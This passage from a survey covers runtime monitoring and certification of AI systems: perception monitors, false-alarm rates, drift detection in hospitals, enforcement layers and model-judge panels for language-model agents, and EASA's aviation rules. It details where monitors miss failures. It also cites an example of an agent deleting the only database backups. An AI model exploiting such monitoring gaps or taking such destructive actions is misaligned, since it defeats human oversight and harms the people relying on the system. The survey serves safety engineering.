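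*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) measured how well such signals work on real driving data. A detector used lidar to find road users, and a monitor had to flag every frame in which the detector had missed one in a strip 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. A monitor based on the detector's confidence did worse than guessing, probably because frames with a missed object tend to be crowded and so usually contain something else that the detector found with high confidence.

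TRIM is a small network that reads statistics of the detector's internal activity over four frames, covering 1.5 seconds. It performed better than chance and better than the same monitor limited to one frame, but only by a modest margin. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained a miss. With its threshold set to catch 95 percent of these, TRIM also flagged 76 percent of the other frames. This produced about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, so an alarm raised the probability of a miss only from 15 to 18 percent. With the threshold set to catch half the misses, it still flagged 24 percent of the other frames. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a signal that takes little computation and can be combined with other evidence, and say that it should not serve as a safety mechanism on its own.

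### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a model's output, whatever the quality of the model. Suppose the shuttle's model estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. Engineers collect n examples that were not used in training and for which they know the true distance. They calculate the size of the error in each and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a tolerated failure rate α, they pick the error q at position

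$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and from then on report each new estimate ŷ as the range from ŷ − q to ŷ + q. The true distance y then satisfies

$$P(\,|y - \hat{y}| \le q\,) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 999 examples and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 m, an estimate of 20 m becomes a range of 18.8 to 21.2 m, and the braking monitor can use the lower end, 18.8 m, to be careful. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the first 950.

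The proof requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails in fog if all the examples came from clear days. It is also doubtful for successive video frames, because they resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the data.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. If the shuttle does 90 percent of its driving by day, coverage of 98 percent by day and 68 percent by night still averages 95 percent. A range around a distance estimate also does not help when the model fails to detect a vehicle at all.

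Very small failure rates require very many examples, as they do in testing. The position k must not exceed n, the number of examples with known answers, so n must be at least 1/α − 1, where α is the allowed failure rate. A range that may miss the true answer only once in a billion cases therefore needs about a billion examples.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 95 percent of the dangerous outputs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. This is far better than any of the measured monitors above. Among a million outputs, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. The probability that an alarm is right is

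$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

There are about 105 false alarms for every correct one. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

If the shuttle's model produces ten outputs a second, this monitor raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A shuttle that stopped for each one could not run a service. If the alarms go to a remote operator instead, an operator who has dismissed a hundred in a row has good reason to expect the next to be false too. The operator may then dismiss a real alarm or switch the monitor off, as pilots might have done if Auto GCAS had intervened too often. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) adds that a false alarm can itself be dangerous if it makes a car brake suddenly on a clear motorway.

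Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If false alarms were independent, three in succession would occur about once in 28 hours. The wait delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which the shuttle travels 2 m at full speed. But frames a tenth of a second apart share the same glare and shadows, so the real improvement would be much smaller.

Designers can also choose a response based on how often the alarm is correct. When 1 alarm in 106 is correct, a response is worthwhile only if it does less than about a hundredth of the harm it would prevent. Slowing down for a few seconds may meet that test, but an emergency stop with passengers standing in the aisle probably does not.

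### Cross-checks between sensors

A cross-check compares two or more independent readings of the same scene and raises an alarm when they conflict, for instance when lidar detects a solid object where the camera model classifies the road as empty. It can reveal an error that the sensors' own confidence scores would not show.

Comparing two sensors does not reveal obstacles that both miss. If each misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million cases. But if just 1 obstacle in 100,000 is hard enough that both miss it, the true rate is about a thousand times higher. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they object to multiplying the failure rates. There is no feasible way to show that the failures are independent, and no strong reason to expect it, because some scenes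 are hard to interpret.

Developers also have to decide what the system does when its sensors disagree. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and classified them as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the lidar classification changed from "other" to "vehicle", alternated between the two, and then went from "bicycle" to "unknown" and back. The software that merged the readings prioritized one sensor and then another, so it never determined where the pedestrian was going. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a particularly poor way to merge sensor readings. Developers now use better methods, but nobody yet knows how to assure them.

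### Rules about behaviour over time

A classification that keeps changing is suspicious even to someone who does not know the right answer. Temporal logic lets engineers write down such suspicions as exact rules about what must hold always, eventually or within a set time. Yang and Wang give this example:

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{distance} < 30\text{ m} \,\wedge\, \text{pedestrian}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.1\text{ s}]}\,(\text{confidence} > 0.8)\big)$$

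A runtime monitor reads a stream of signals, such as distances, labels and confidence scores, and reports whether a given rule holds. For example, a rule might require that whenever the model reports a pedestrian less than 30 m away, its confidence exceeds 0.8 at some point within the next tenth of a second. The monitor misses problems that no rule covers or that leave no trace in the signals.

NASA researchers developed a larger set of rules for a system that steers an uncrewed aircraft along a runway's centreline. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its heading is off. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a rule that raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts longer than ten seconds. Another rule tolerates outputs outside the normal range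 for up to two seconds, because the steering can absorb a brief error. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extends the list to 28 rules. For example, the network's outputs must not freeze or jump about, and an aircraft near the right edge of the runway must not keep pointing right.

Many of the thresholds came from experiments in a flight simulator. The network was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m., but it steered well until early afternoon. Later in the day the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway and the system effectively stopped working, so the researchers limited its use to between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. They also placed a black square on the image to imitate dirt on the lens. The square did little harm in most positions, but it could make the system fail when it was near the horizon or the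 front wheel.

The NASA monitor compares the position of the dirt with a map of the sensitive areas, because shutting the network down for every speck would cause many false alarms. If the dirt lies in a sensitive area, the monitor switches to a second network that is less accurate overall but less affected by dirt. He and Schumann report no detection or false-alarm rates, so their work mainly shows how to turn experiments into rules that a computer can check. The method provides no rules for conditions that nobody simulated.

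Yang and Wang tested their monitor, FAME, in a driving simulator. FAME enforces rules they call contracts, which set time limits on signals observable from outside the network. Their main rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead to keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The perception network failed without any sign of it in 31 of the difficult runs, and FAME detected 29 of these failures. In one of them, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the network stopped detecting a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. FAME raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

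Yang and Wang judged failures largely by the same rule that the monitor checks, which makes the 94 percent detection rate less impressive. FAME raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 percent per run. If each run represents one encounter with a pedestrian, a shuttle with 200 encounters a day could brake needlessly about seven times a day.

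### Guarantees and coverage

Yang and Wang criticise out-of-distribution detectors and uncertainty estimates for depending on a particular model and dataset and giving no firm guarantee. A temporal-logic monitor is guaranteed to report every violation of its rule that appears in its signals, but the guarantee does not extend to failures the rule leaves out. In the two failures that FAME missed, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. Yang and Wang propose a rule that no real pedestrian may be labelled a statue. A simulator can check this because it holds the true identity of every object, but a car on the road has only the network's label.

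This is the best argument for statistical monitors. A crude check of brightness and edges rejected every image in which heavy noise had misled the runway network, even though nobody can write a formula for "this does not look like anything I was trained on". The criticism is still correct about what such a monitor can contribute to a safety argument. Catching half of a model's errors, as the three runway monitors did together, halves the number of times a backup must step in. This is useful, but it barely narrows the gap to aviation's targets, and adding more monitors of the same kind would not keep halving the errors, because they often miss the same ones.

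Bloomfield and Rushby use the protection of nuclear power stations to show how unproven monitors can be useful. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system, while the limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. In a car, a learned monitor could likewise slow the vehicle or change lanes early, so that a simple, proven emergency brake seldom has to act. This seems the right use for statistical monitors, provided that nobody counts them as proof. Their alarms are also useful in aggregate, because although a single low-confidence frame means little, a vehicle that produces twice as many as others in its fleet may have a dirty sensor.

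### Slow changes in medicine

A hospital model can become unreliable over months without any individual output looking strange. One cause is data drift, a change in the inputs, which can happen when the patient population changes or a laboratory replaces a test. Another is concept drift, in which the inputs look the same but the outcomes they predict change, as when a new treatment improves the outlook for patients with the same test results. A monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect concept drift.

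Small, steady changes call for a method that accumulates evidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, for radiology images. If $x_t$ is today's average of some measurement, μ its normal value and k a small allowance for chance, the monitor computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

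and raises an alarm when S passes a limit. Suppose a blood test normally averages 200, the allowance is 2 and the limit is 20. If the average rises to 205, S grows by 3 a day and passes the limit on the seventh day. An alarm that required a single day's average to exceed 220 would never sound.

The Israeli health organisation Clalit uses a model to predict which patients are at risk of hospitalisation. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 a monitor on the model's inputs detected a shift in the values of one blood test, and that a similar shift in a more influential input could have changed the risk scores.

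*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff compare scanner settings and patient characteristics with earlier data and plot weekly use on control charts. Two algorithms dropped to zero runs, one because someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the scans no longer reached it. Another algorithm kept crashing on the large, thinly sliced images from a new type of CT scanner. When it produced no result, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes for the work instead of 19. These failures all left results missing, but finding a wrong result that looked normal still depended on a person checking it.

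The most direct test of a model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but outcomes may be known too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) modelled a mental-health classifier that assesses 300 cases a day. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors that did not use outcomes gave no reliable signal. With 22 inputs to test at every step, some crossed the alarm threshold by chance even before anything had changed. A detector that used outcomes reacted soon after the decline began if it received them immediately, but with realistic delays of months to years it never reacted within the simulated period.

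Sometimes a model's prediction can't be checked against the outcome. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient who then recovers, nobody can tell whether the warning was false or the treatment worked. Automation can also remove the people who would have noticed mistakes. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that once radiologists stop reading the X-rays an AI system has passed as normal, hospitals lose the audits that compare one reader's report with another's.

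*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to detect drift without waiting for outcomes. The study used past records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate deploying a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. The detector compared the model's outputs over the latest 14 days with its outputs on earlier patients. It found a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model's accuracy score for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An upgrade of a third blood test caused no detectable shift. The detector found no shift over the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but it did find one in April 2020, during the first wave. Averages over a long period or a whole hospital can evidently hide a change that matters to some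 patients.

Splitting the data by hospital helps a little. In a simulated network of hospitals, *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) found that separate monitors at each site outperformed a central one by 1.4 to 10.3 percent. When sites had no reference data of their own, the best version scored 74.3 percent on a measure that combines the share of drifts detected with the share of alarms that were correct. But splitting the data leaves fewer patients for each test, and *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that detection depends heavily on sample size.

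A more dependable remedy is to keep establishing the correct answer for some cases. For the chest X-rays, radiologists could read a random sample of those the AI system has passed as normal. If they read 300 and find no mistakes, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 were wrongly passed. To show fewer than 1 in 1,000, they would have to read about 3,000 without finding a mistake, and they would have to start again whenever the scanner, the patients or the model changed.

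## Checking the actions of language models and agents

A monitor can check a steering command against a numerical limit, but no formula measures how close a language model's text, such as a summary of a patient's visit, is to causing harm. Many language models now also act through software tools. These systems, called agents, receive a task in ordinary language and decide at each step whether to search a database, send an email or change a setting. A hospital agent might draft and send a referral, an agent in an aircraft workshop might close a repair order, and one in a grid control room might request a change in power flows.

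Usually nobody can write down the safe set for such work, and a monitor that examines one step at a time can miss harm caused by a combination of steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and then emails someone outside the organisation. The agent has permission for both steps, but together they may leak confidential data. An agent may also take different steps each time it does the same task, so engineers have no single procedure to verify in advance.

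### One check from start to finish

The usual remedy is an enforcement layer between the agent and its tools. *The Missing Layer* (2026) gives sample rules for a hospital agent that suggests doses. A check under such rules might run as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format, with separate fields for the patient, drug, dose and frequency.
2. The layer gathers context from sources other than the agent, such as the patient's allergies and current medicines, and looks up the agent's earlier steps.
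3. It applies the rules. One requires a search for contraindications (reasons not to give this patient this drug), and another keeps one patient's information out of a session about someone else.
4. It allows the action, alters it (for instance by cutting a 30-day supply to three days), asks a person or refuses. Under the sample rules, a contraindication leads to a refusal and an urgent entry in a queue for staff.
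5. It records the proposal, the facts it used, the version of the rule, the decision and the outcome.

A correct rule can still fail when the facts needed to apply it are missing. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) collected actions that the user wanted and that looked proper, but broke an organisation's policy because a fact needed to judge them was hidden when the agent acted. For example, an agent might send an accurate, well-written discharge letter to a relative whom the patient has barred from seeing it.

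Checks on text have the same weakness. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) divides the checking of a question-answering system into four decisions: whether to accept the question, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to answer, and whether to release the answer. Without the retrieved evidence, the release check's accuracy fell from 96.0 to 69.5 percent, although the checking method had not changed.

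Asking a person to approve an action helps only if the system waits for the reply before acting. Some systems report an action only after it has taken effect, so Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes that each record state whether the approval could have stopped the action.

### Rules about what happened earlier

Temporal logic can express rules about an agent's past as well as about a perception system's signals. For example:

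$$\mathbf{G}\;\forall x\,\big(\text{delete}(x) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{approved}(x)\big)$$

Here **O** means "at some earlier time", so the agent may delete something only if someone has already approved deleting it. Other rules add a time limit, such as requiring consent to be less than 24 hours old.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules of this type to recordings of agents in software tests. The rules flagged 71.8 percent of 483 harmful sequences, but in another collection they also flagged 29.3 percent of 123 harmless runs. For harmless runs on banking tasks, the rate was 79.2 percent. That collection contained no approvals, so every payment or deletion counted as unapproved and the rules only identified risky kinds of action. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that these general rules could help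 people choose which runs to review but are too imprecise to block actions automatically.

To prevent harm, a rule must also fire in time. Among 1,931 harmful runs in the second collection, a rule fired before the final harmful step in 52.4 percent and only at that step in 17.7 percent. No rule fired in the remaining 29.9 percent.

### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues, whose paper has the subtitle *Policies on Paths*, generalise such rules to scores between 0 and 1. Each policy j is a function

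$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

A is the agent's identity and registered purpose, $P_i$ is the path of steps it has completed, and $s^*$ is the step it proposes. Σ contains facts shared by all the organisation's agents. In a blinded drug trial, Σ could show that one agent has seen which patients received the drug, so that this agent may not pass results to the agent that assesses them. The output is the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same output, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

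A policy engine combines the scores into the probability that the step violates at least one policy:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Suppose a hospital agent is about to email a referral to an outside clinic, and three policies apply. The first returns 1 if an external message lacks human approval and 0 otherwise. The second divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has read by 10, the maximum sensitivity. The third divides the number of completed steps by a limit of 50.

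Without an approval, v is 1, so the engine pauses the task and asks a clinician. The clinician's approval becomes part of the path. If the agent has now completed five steps and read only data of sensitivity 2, the score is

$$v = 1 - (1-0)(1-0.2)(1-0.1) = 0.28$$

If one of those five steps opened psychiatric notes of sensitivity 8, the same email scores 0.82. An access-control list would treat the two cases alike because it checks only the agent and the type of action. An instruction in the prompt might make the agent less likely to open the notes, but it can't stop the email. The engine can let a step pass, pause or redirect the task (as it did when it asked the clinician), or block the step and end the task. The organisation decides when the engine does each.

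The organisation also sets a risk budget B for all its agents together. If u is the value of a completed task and $v_T$ the score at its last step, the aim is

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum u\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum v_T\Big] \le B$$

Value has to be part of the aim because an engine could otherwise meet any budget by blocking everything. Suppose the budget B is 0.5 and 20 other tasks are under way, each with a final score of 0.01. Together with the first referral they use 0.48, which is within the budget. With the second they would use 1.02, so the engine would have to stop or change something. The framework does not specify which task that should be.

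Multiplying the scores is correct only if the policies fail independently. Many small scores also add up. Twenty policies at 0.03 each give a combined score of 0.46, which might block a step that no single policy would block. The budget also counts only a task's last step. If the agent sends the referral and then files a copy internally, the sensitivity policy returns 0 for the filing, and the budget counts the task as 0.12 instead of 0.28.

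A more basic problem is that nobody has yet shown that a score of 0.28 corresponds to a violation in 28 percent of cases. Kaptein and colleagues call this calibration the central open problem. They report no experiments. All three are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine that currently scores severity rather than probability. Until someone calibrates the scores against real violations, the risk budget can help set priorities but can't support a safety claim like those in aviation.

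### A layer that keeps watching a robot

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents an enforcement layer for robots that keeps checking an action after it has begun. In the paper's example, a robot must fetch an object from a room it shares with people. The layer allows the grasp but lowers its force and speed. When someone comes close, the layer pauses the robot and involves a human supervisor. The robot resumes when the area is clear.

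In simulation, the layer stopped 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions, rejected no authorised actions and added less than a microsecond of delay before each action. Two designs that check actions only beforehand stopped the same share, so continued monitoring helped only after an action had started. When something went wrong during execution, the robot continued unsafely in 22.2 percent of cases with the layer, compared with 100 percent with the other two designs.

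These figures partly reflect the simulation's assumptions. The layer detected 61.3 percent of violations during execution, but the researchers had assigned it detection probabilities that average 60 percent. It made no false rejections because the line between permitted and forbidden actions was unusually clear. Detection was worst for people coming too close, at 24.8 percent, because the layer used the proximity signal only in the setting meant for shared spaces. An operator who chose another setting in a shared space would therefore lose the protection that matters most to bystanders.

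### A panel of model judges

Some decisions depend on interpreting meaning correctly. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space and finds a folder labelled "active". The agent takes the label to mean backups in progress and deletes the folder. The command is valid and the agent has permission to issue it, but the folder contains the only backups from which the database could be restored.

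He and Yu give such proposals to a panel of language models with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The panel has two members for low-risk actions, four for medium-risk actions and seven for high-risk actions. Members that have been reliable in the past have more weight in the vote, and a confident objection from certain roles vetoes the action. The members can't carry out actions themselves, and a separate gate carries out only what the panel has approved.

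They tested the design on invented changes to cloud computing systems. The figures are percentages of unsafe and safe proposals respectively.

| Check | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7 | 2.1 |
| Agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5 | 8.7 |
| Panel using one model | 21.0 | 6.8 |
| Panel using different models | 0.3 | 3.1 |

A panel of copies did no better than self-review, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. Even the mixed panel would have approved 8.4 percent of unsafe proposals if its members' errors had coincided completely. Its 0.3 percent result also rests on a small sample, about two approvals in 600 trials (120 scenarios, each run five times).

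The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. A maintenance order can wait that long, but the shuttle at full speed would travel 14 to 41 metres in that time. He and Yu did not test the panel on physical systems whose failure could injure people.

### Hard limits and semantic judgements

A check against a hard limit always returns the same result for the same data. Examples of hard limits are permissions, dose ranges and the physical interlock that stops a machine while its guard is open. A semantic judgement is an interpretation of meaning, such as whether a clinical note reflects what the patient said, and will sometimes be wrong.

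Checking a single requirement can take both simple code and interpretation. The sample dosing rules in *The Missing Layer* require every recommendation to cite an approved pharmacology source. Simple code can confirm that the citation exists and that the source is on the approved list, but someone or something has to interpret the cited passage to decide whether it supports the dose.

Hard limits can still fail when their data are wrong. If a drug's limit is 10 mg per kilogram and a clerk enters a 70 kg patient's weight in pounds, the software allows 1,540 mg instead of 700 mg. A physical interlock doesn't depend on records, but it does need a working sensor or switch.

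It seems sensible to let semantic judges tighten the hard limits but not loosen them. The dose then stays within its permitted range even if a judge wrongly approves a prescription, and a wrong objection leads to a delay or a review. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar separation for hospital devices. Fixed code determines which data the agent can read, which proposals it can make and what effects those proposals can have, while the language model stays outside the trusted part of the system. The design has not yet been tested on a physical device or a clinical network.

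Hard limits can make an agent safer while keeping it useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple fixed checks before each tool call improved both safety and task success in benchmark tests, because they blocked actions that would have corrupted data and made the task impossible to complete.

### Whether runtime assurance carries over to agents

The Simplex design and safety filters work with any primary controller, so an agent could in principle serve as one. The electricity grid is a good place to test this because physics determines its safe set, and most work on agents lacks such a set.

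*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) checks an agent's proposals with a mathematical model of the power grid. It calculates the state of the network after the proposed action and releases the action only if the network stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limit, and not too many customers lose power. In a test on a small network, a program that made random proposals stood in for the agent and produced 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. A check of the proposals' format released all 421, while the check with the grid model released none. The grid-model check made 95 percent of its decisions in no more than 0.44 milliseconds.

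Rafy used the same model as the check to decide which actions were unsafe, so the perfect score shows only that the software follows its own rule. When the real power lines could carry 20 percent less than the model assumed, the check accepted 30.09 percent of unsafe actions. The shuttle's monitor fails in the same way when its calculations assume a dry road but it is raining.

An agent and its checker may also rely on the same faulty information. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated requests, all close to the voltage limit, to let solar installations feed more power into a local grid. When the records listed an installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, an ordinary check approved 42 percent of unsafe requests. Xia then added independent meter readings and a trial step that carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the grid's response with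 the prediction. These additions cut approvals to 12 percent of unsafe requests. When the records were correct, however, the stricter check rejected 22 percent of safe requests, while the ordinary one rejected 3 percent.

Xia also gave the stricter check to two commercial language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93 percent of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations. In 164 unsafe cases, Haiku had 10 violations when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, while Sonnet had 11 and 14. Almost all came from actions the check had wrongly passed. Enforcement still matters for an agent that does not check its actions. A simple program that never used the tool caused 72 violations, and requiring the check prevented all of them but also blocked everything useful the program would have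 done.

Providing a safe fallback is also harder for agents. In a Simplex system, every accepted command leaves the machine in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. An agent's enforcement layer usually only refuses the action, which is safe only if no immediate action is needed. Refusing a switching operation on an overloaded grid may leave the overload in place, and stopping an agent halfway through a series of changes may leave equipment in a state nobody planned. Undoing the earlier steps is not always possible. In the robot simulation by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in only 53.3 percent of cases.

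The separation between the component that proposes an action and the one that permits it carries over to language models and agents. The mathematical guarantee carries over only where engineers have an accurate model of the controlled system, independent measurements and a safe fallback. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test for AI advice in industrial plants, uses the separation but explicitly does not claim the guarantee. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting runtime assurance methods to language models as an open question.

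### Agents in use in 2026

Accounts of practical use mostly describe agents with little authority of their own. According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), agents in healthcare mainly find evidence, draft documents and propose actions for a clinician to confirm. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about power systems, where agents give advice and leave the calculations to established engineering software. This suits existing practice because engineers already check such calculations against voltage and line limits before using them (*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, 2026).

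*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) examines a platform that uses a language model to search and summarise patient records. It classifies users' prompts by whether they restrict the model to evidence in the record, specify what to do when information is missing, and limit which part of the record to search. These instructions are useful, but a prompt can't enforce them, so a clinician who relies on a summary must still be able to check it against the record. Some systems have more authority, including one in a Utah pilot that can issue certain prescriptions without a doctor's visit.

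## Certification before use, with aviation as the main case

An aviation authority has to certify an aircraft's design before the aircraft carries passengers, so the manufacturer cannot decide alone that its monitors and backups are good enough. The authority demands more evidence when the possible harm is worse. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now trying to fit machine learning into this system.

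### From the hazard class to the evidence

A neural network can find the runway in camera images and calculate how far the aircraft is from its approach path. EASA uses a similar product, a visual landing guidance system, as a worked example in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning.

Approval starts with the hazard class, which depends on how the crew uses the network. If the network only displays a guidance symbol to pilots who can see the runway, a wrong symbol distracts them and somewhat reduces the safety margin, so the failure is probably classed as major. If the autopilot follows the network through cloud, the same error could make it fly the aircraft into the ground, which is catastrophic.

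The hazard class determines the assurance level, meaning how thoroughly the developer must show that it has found and removed design errors. For conventional software, the levels come from DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept:

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives to meet | Of these, objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 |
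| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 |

Moving from level A to level C removes most of the independent checking and the most demanding coverage tests, but only nine objectives. Levels A, B and C all call for low-level requirements and tests against them, and a neural network has no such requirements. So even the version that only displays a symbol cannot be certified in the normal way.

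EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes as the counterpart of the development assurance used for conventional software. The developer justifies the data, the training process and the tests of the finished model, instead of tracing each part of the program to a requirement.

The developer first writes down who will use the system and when, then defines its operational domain, and derives narrower limits for the network from both. For the runway finder, those limits might cover distance, approach angle, sun position, visibility, runway width and surface condition. The training and test data must represent all the conditions within these limits. If the developer divides each of the six conditions into five bands, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and 100 images of each would come to about 1.6 million. A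 seventh condition with five bands would multiply that by five. Real datasets will have gaps, and the developer has to explain why those gaps do not matter.

The training and test sets must also be independent, with traceable origins and checked labels. The developer must then show that the network performs well on new images from its domain (generalisation) and despite small disturbances (robustness). The developer largely decides how to show this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them.

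If this evidence leaves too much risk, the developer adds what EASA calls safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor and a backup. Suppose the network gives misleading guidance once in 10,000 approaches, and the aircraft makes one approach every two flight hours. That is one failure in 20,000 hours, five times the limit for a major failure. A monitor that catches 99 percent of the errors reduces the rate to one in 2 million hours. This meets the limit for a major failure but is still five times the limit for a hazardous one and 500 times the limit for a catastrophic one. The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested together caught only about half of the errors, which would not be enough to meet even the limit for a major failure.

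The last part of the evidence concerns operation. In *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation training article published by Halldale, EASA explains that the responsible organisations must define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep records that an investigator can follow. The network must not learn while in use, so developers retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change process.

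### EASA's proposal for Levels 1 and 2

EASA put these ideas into a formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it published on 10 November 2025. It classifies systems by how much authority they have. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) defines the levels as follows:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions.
- Level 1 assists people in obtaining information, analysing it or deciding.
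- Level 2 makes decisions or acts automatically, in cooperation with people who oversee it.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

The runway finder is Level 1 when it displays a symbol and Level 2 when the autopilot follows its output under the pilots' supervision. The level of authority does not determine the hazard class, because a Level 1 system can also contribute to an accident if pilots trust it when they should not.

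The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at both Level 1 and Level 2. Before applying for approval, an organisation must assess ordinary equipment failures as well as hazards specific to AI, such as inputs from outside the operational domain. Users must get explanations that suit the situation. A pilot reading a guidance symbol needs to know when to disregard it, while one supervising an autopilot also needs to know what it is about to do and have time and a practical way to take over. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and recommends asking whether the expected human role is realistic when something goes wrong.

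The evidence required for an AI tool depends on how much people rely on its output. A tool used in design or maintenance may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If an organisation relies on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification at a level that matches the risk.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers. It told Halldale that it opposes rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, and that it considers "black box" systems unsuitable. Taken literally, this position would exclude Level 2 and probably most neural networks. The objection is strong where pilots have time to judge. It is weaker for emergencies lasting a few seconds, since Auto GCAS (which uses no learned model) saved a pilot because it could act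 without pilot input. Approvals at this level may be far off anyway. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA expects none before 2035.

### What is still missing

The first proposal is general, and a second must connect it to the binding rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, including those for aircraft design, flight operations, drones and air traffic management. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that the uses of AI in aviation differ widely, from spotting debris on a runway to resolving conflicts between aircraft.

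Neither proposal is law yet. Comments on the first closed on 10 March 2026, and in September *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled the second proposal for the first quarter of 2026 and the final decisions on both for 2027. The second proposal is late, and in early December 2026 it was not among the newest entries on EASA's consultation list. The delay matters because the general specifications need only a decision by the agency, while the changes to binding rules also need a regulation from the European Commission. In the meantime, EASA can apply its concept paper to individual projects through documents that record the special conditions for each certification.

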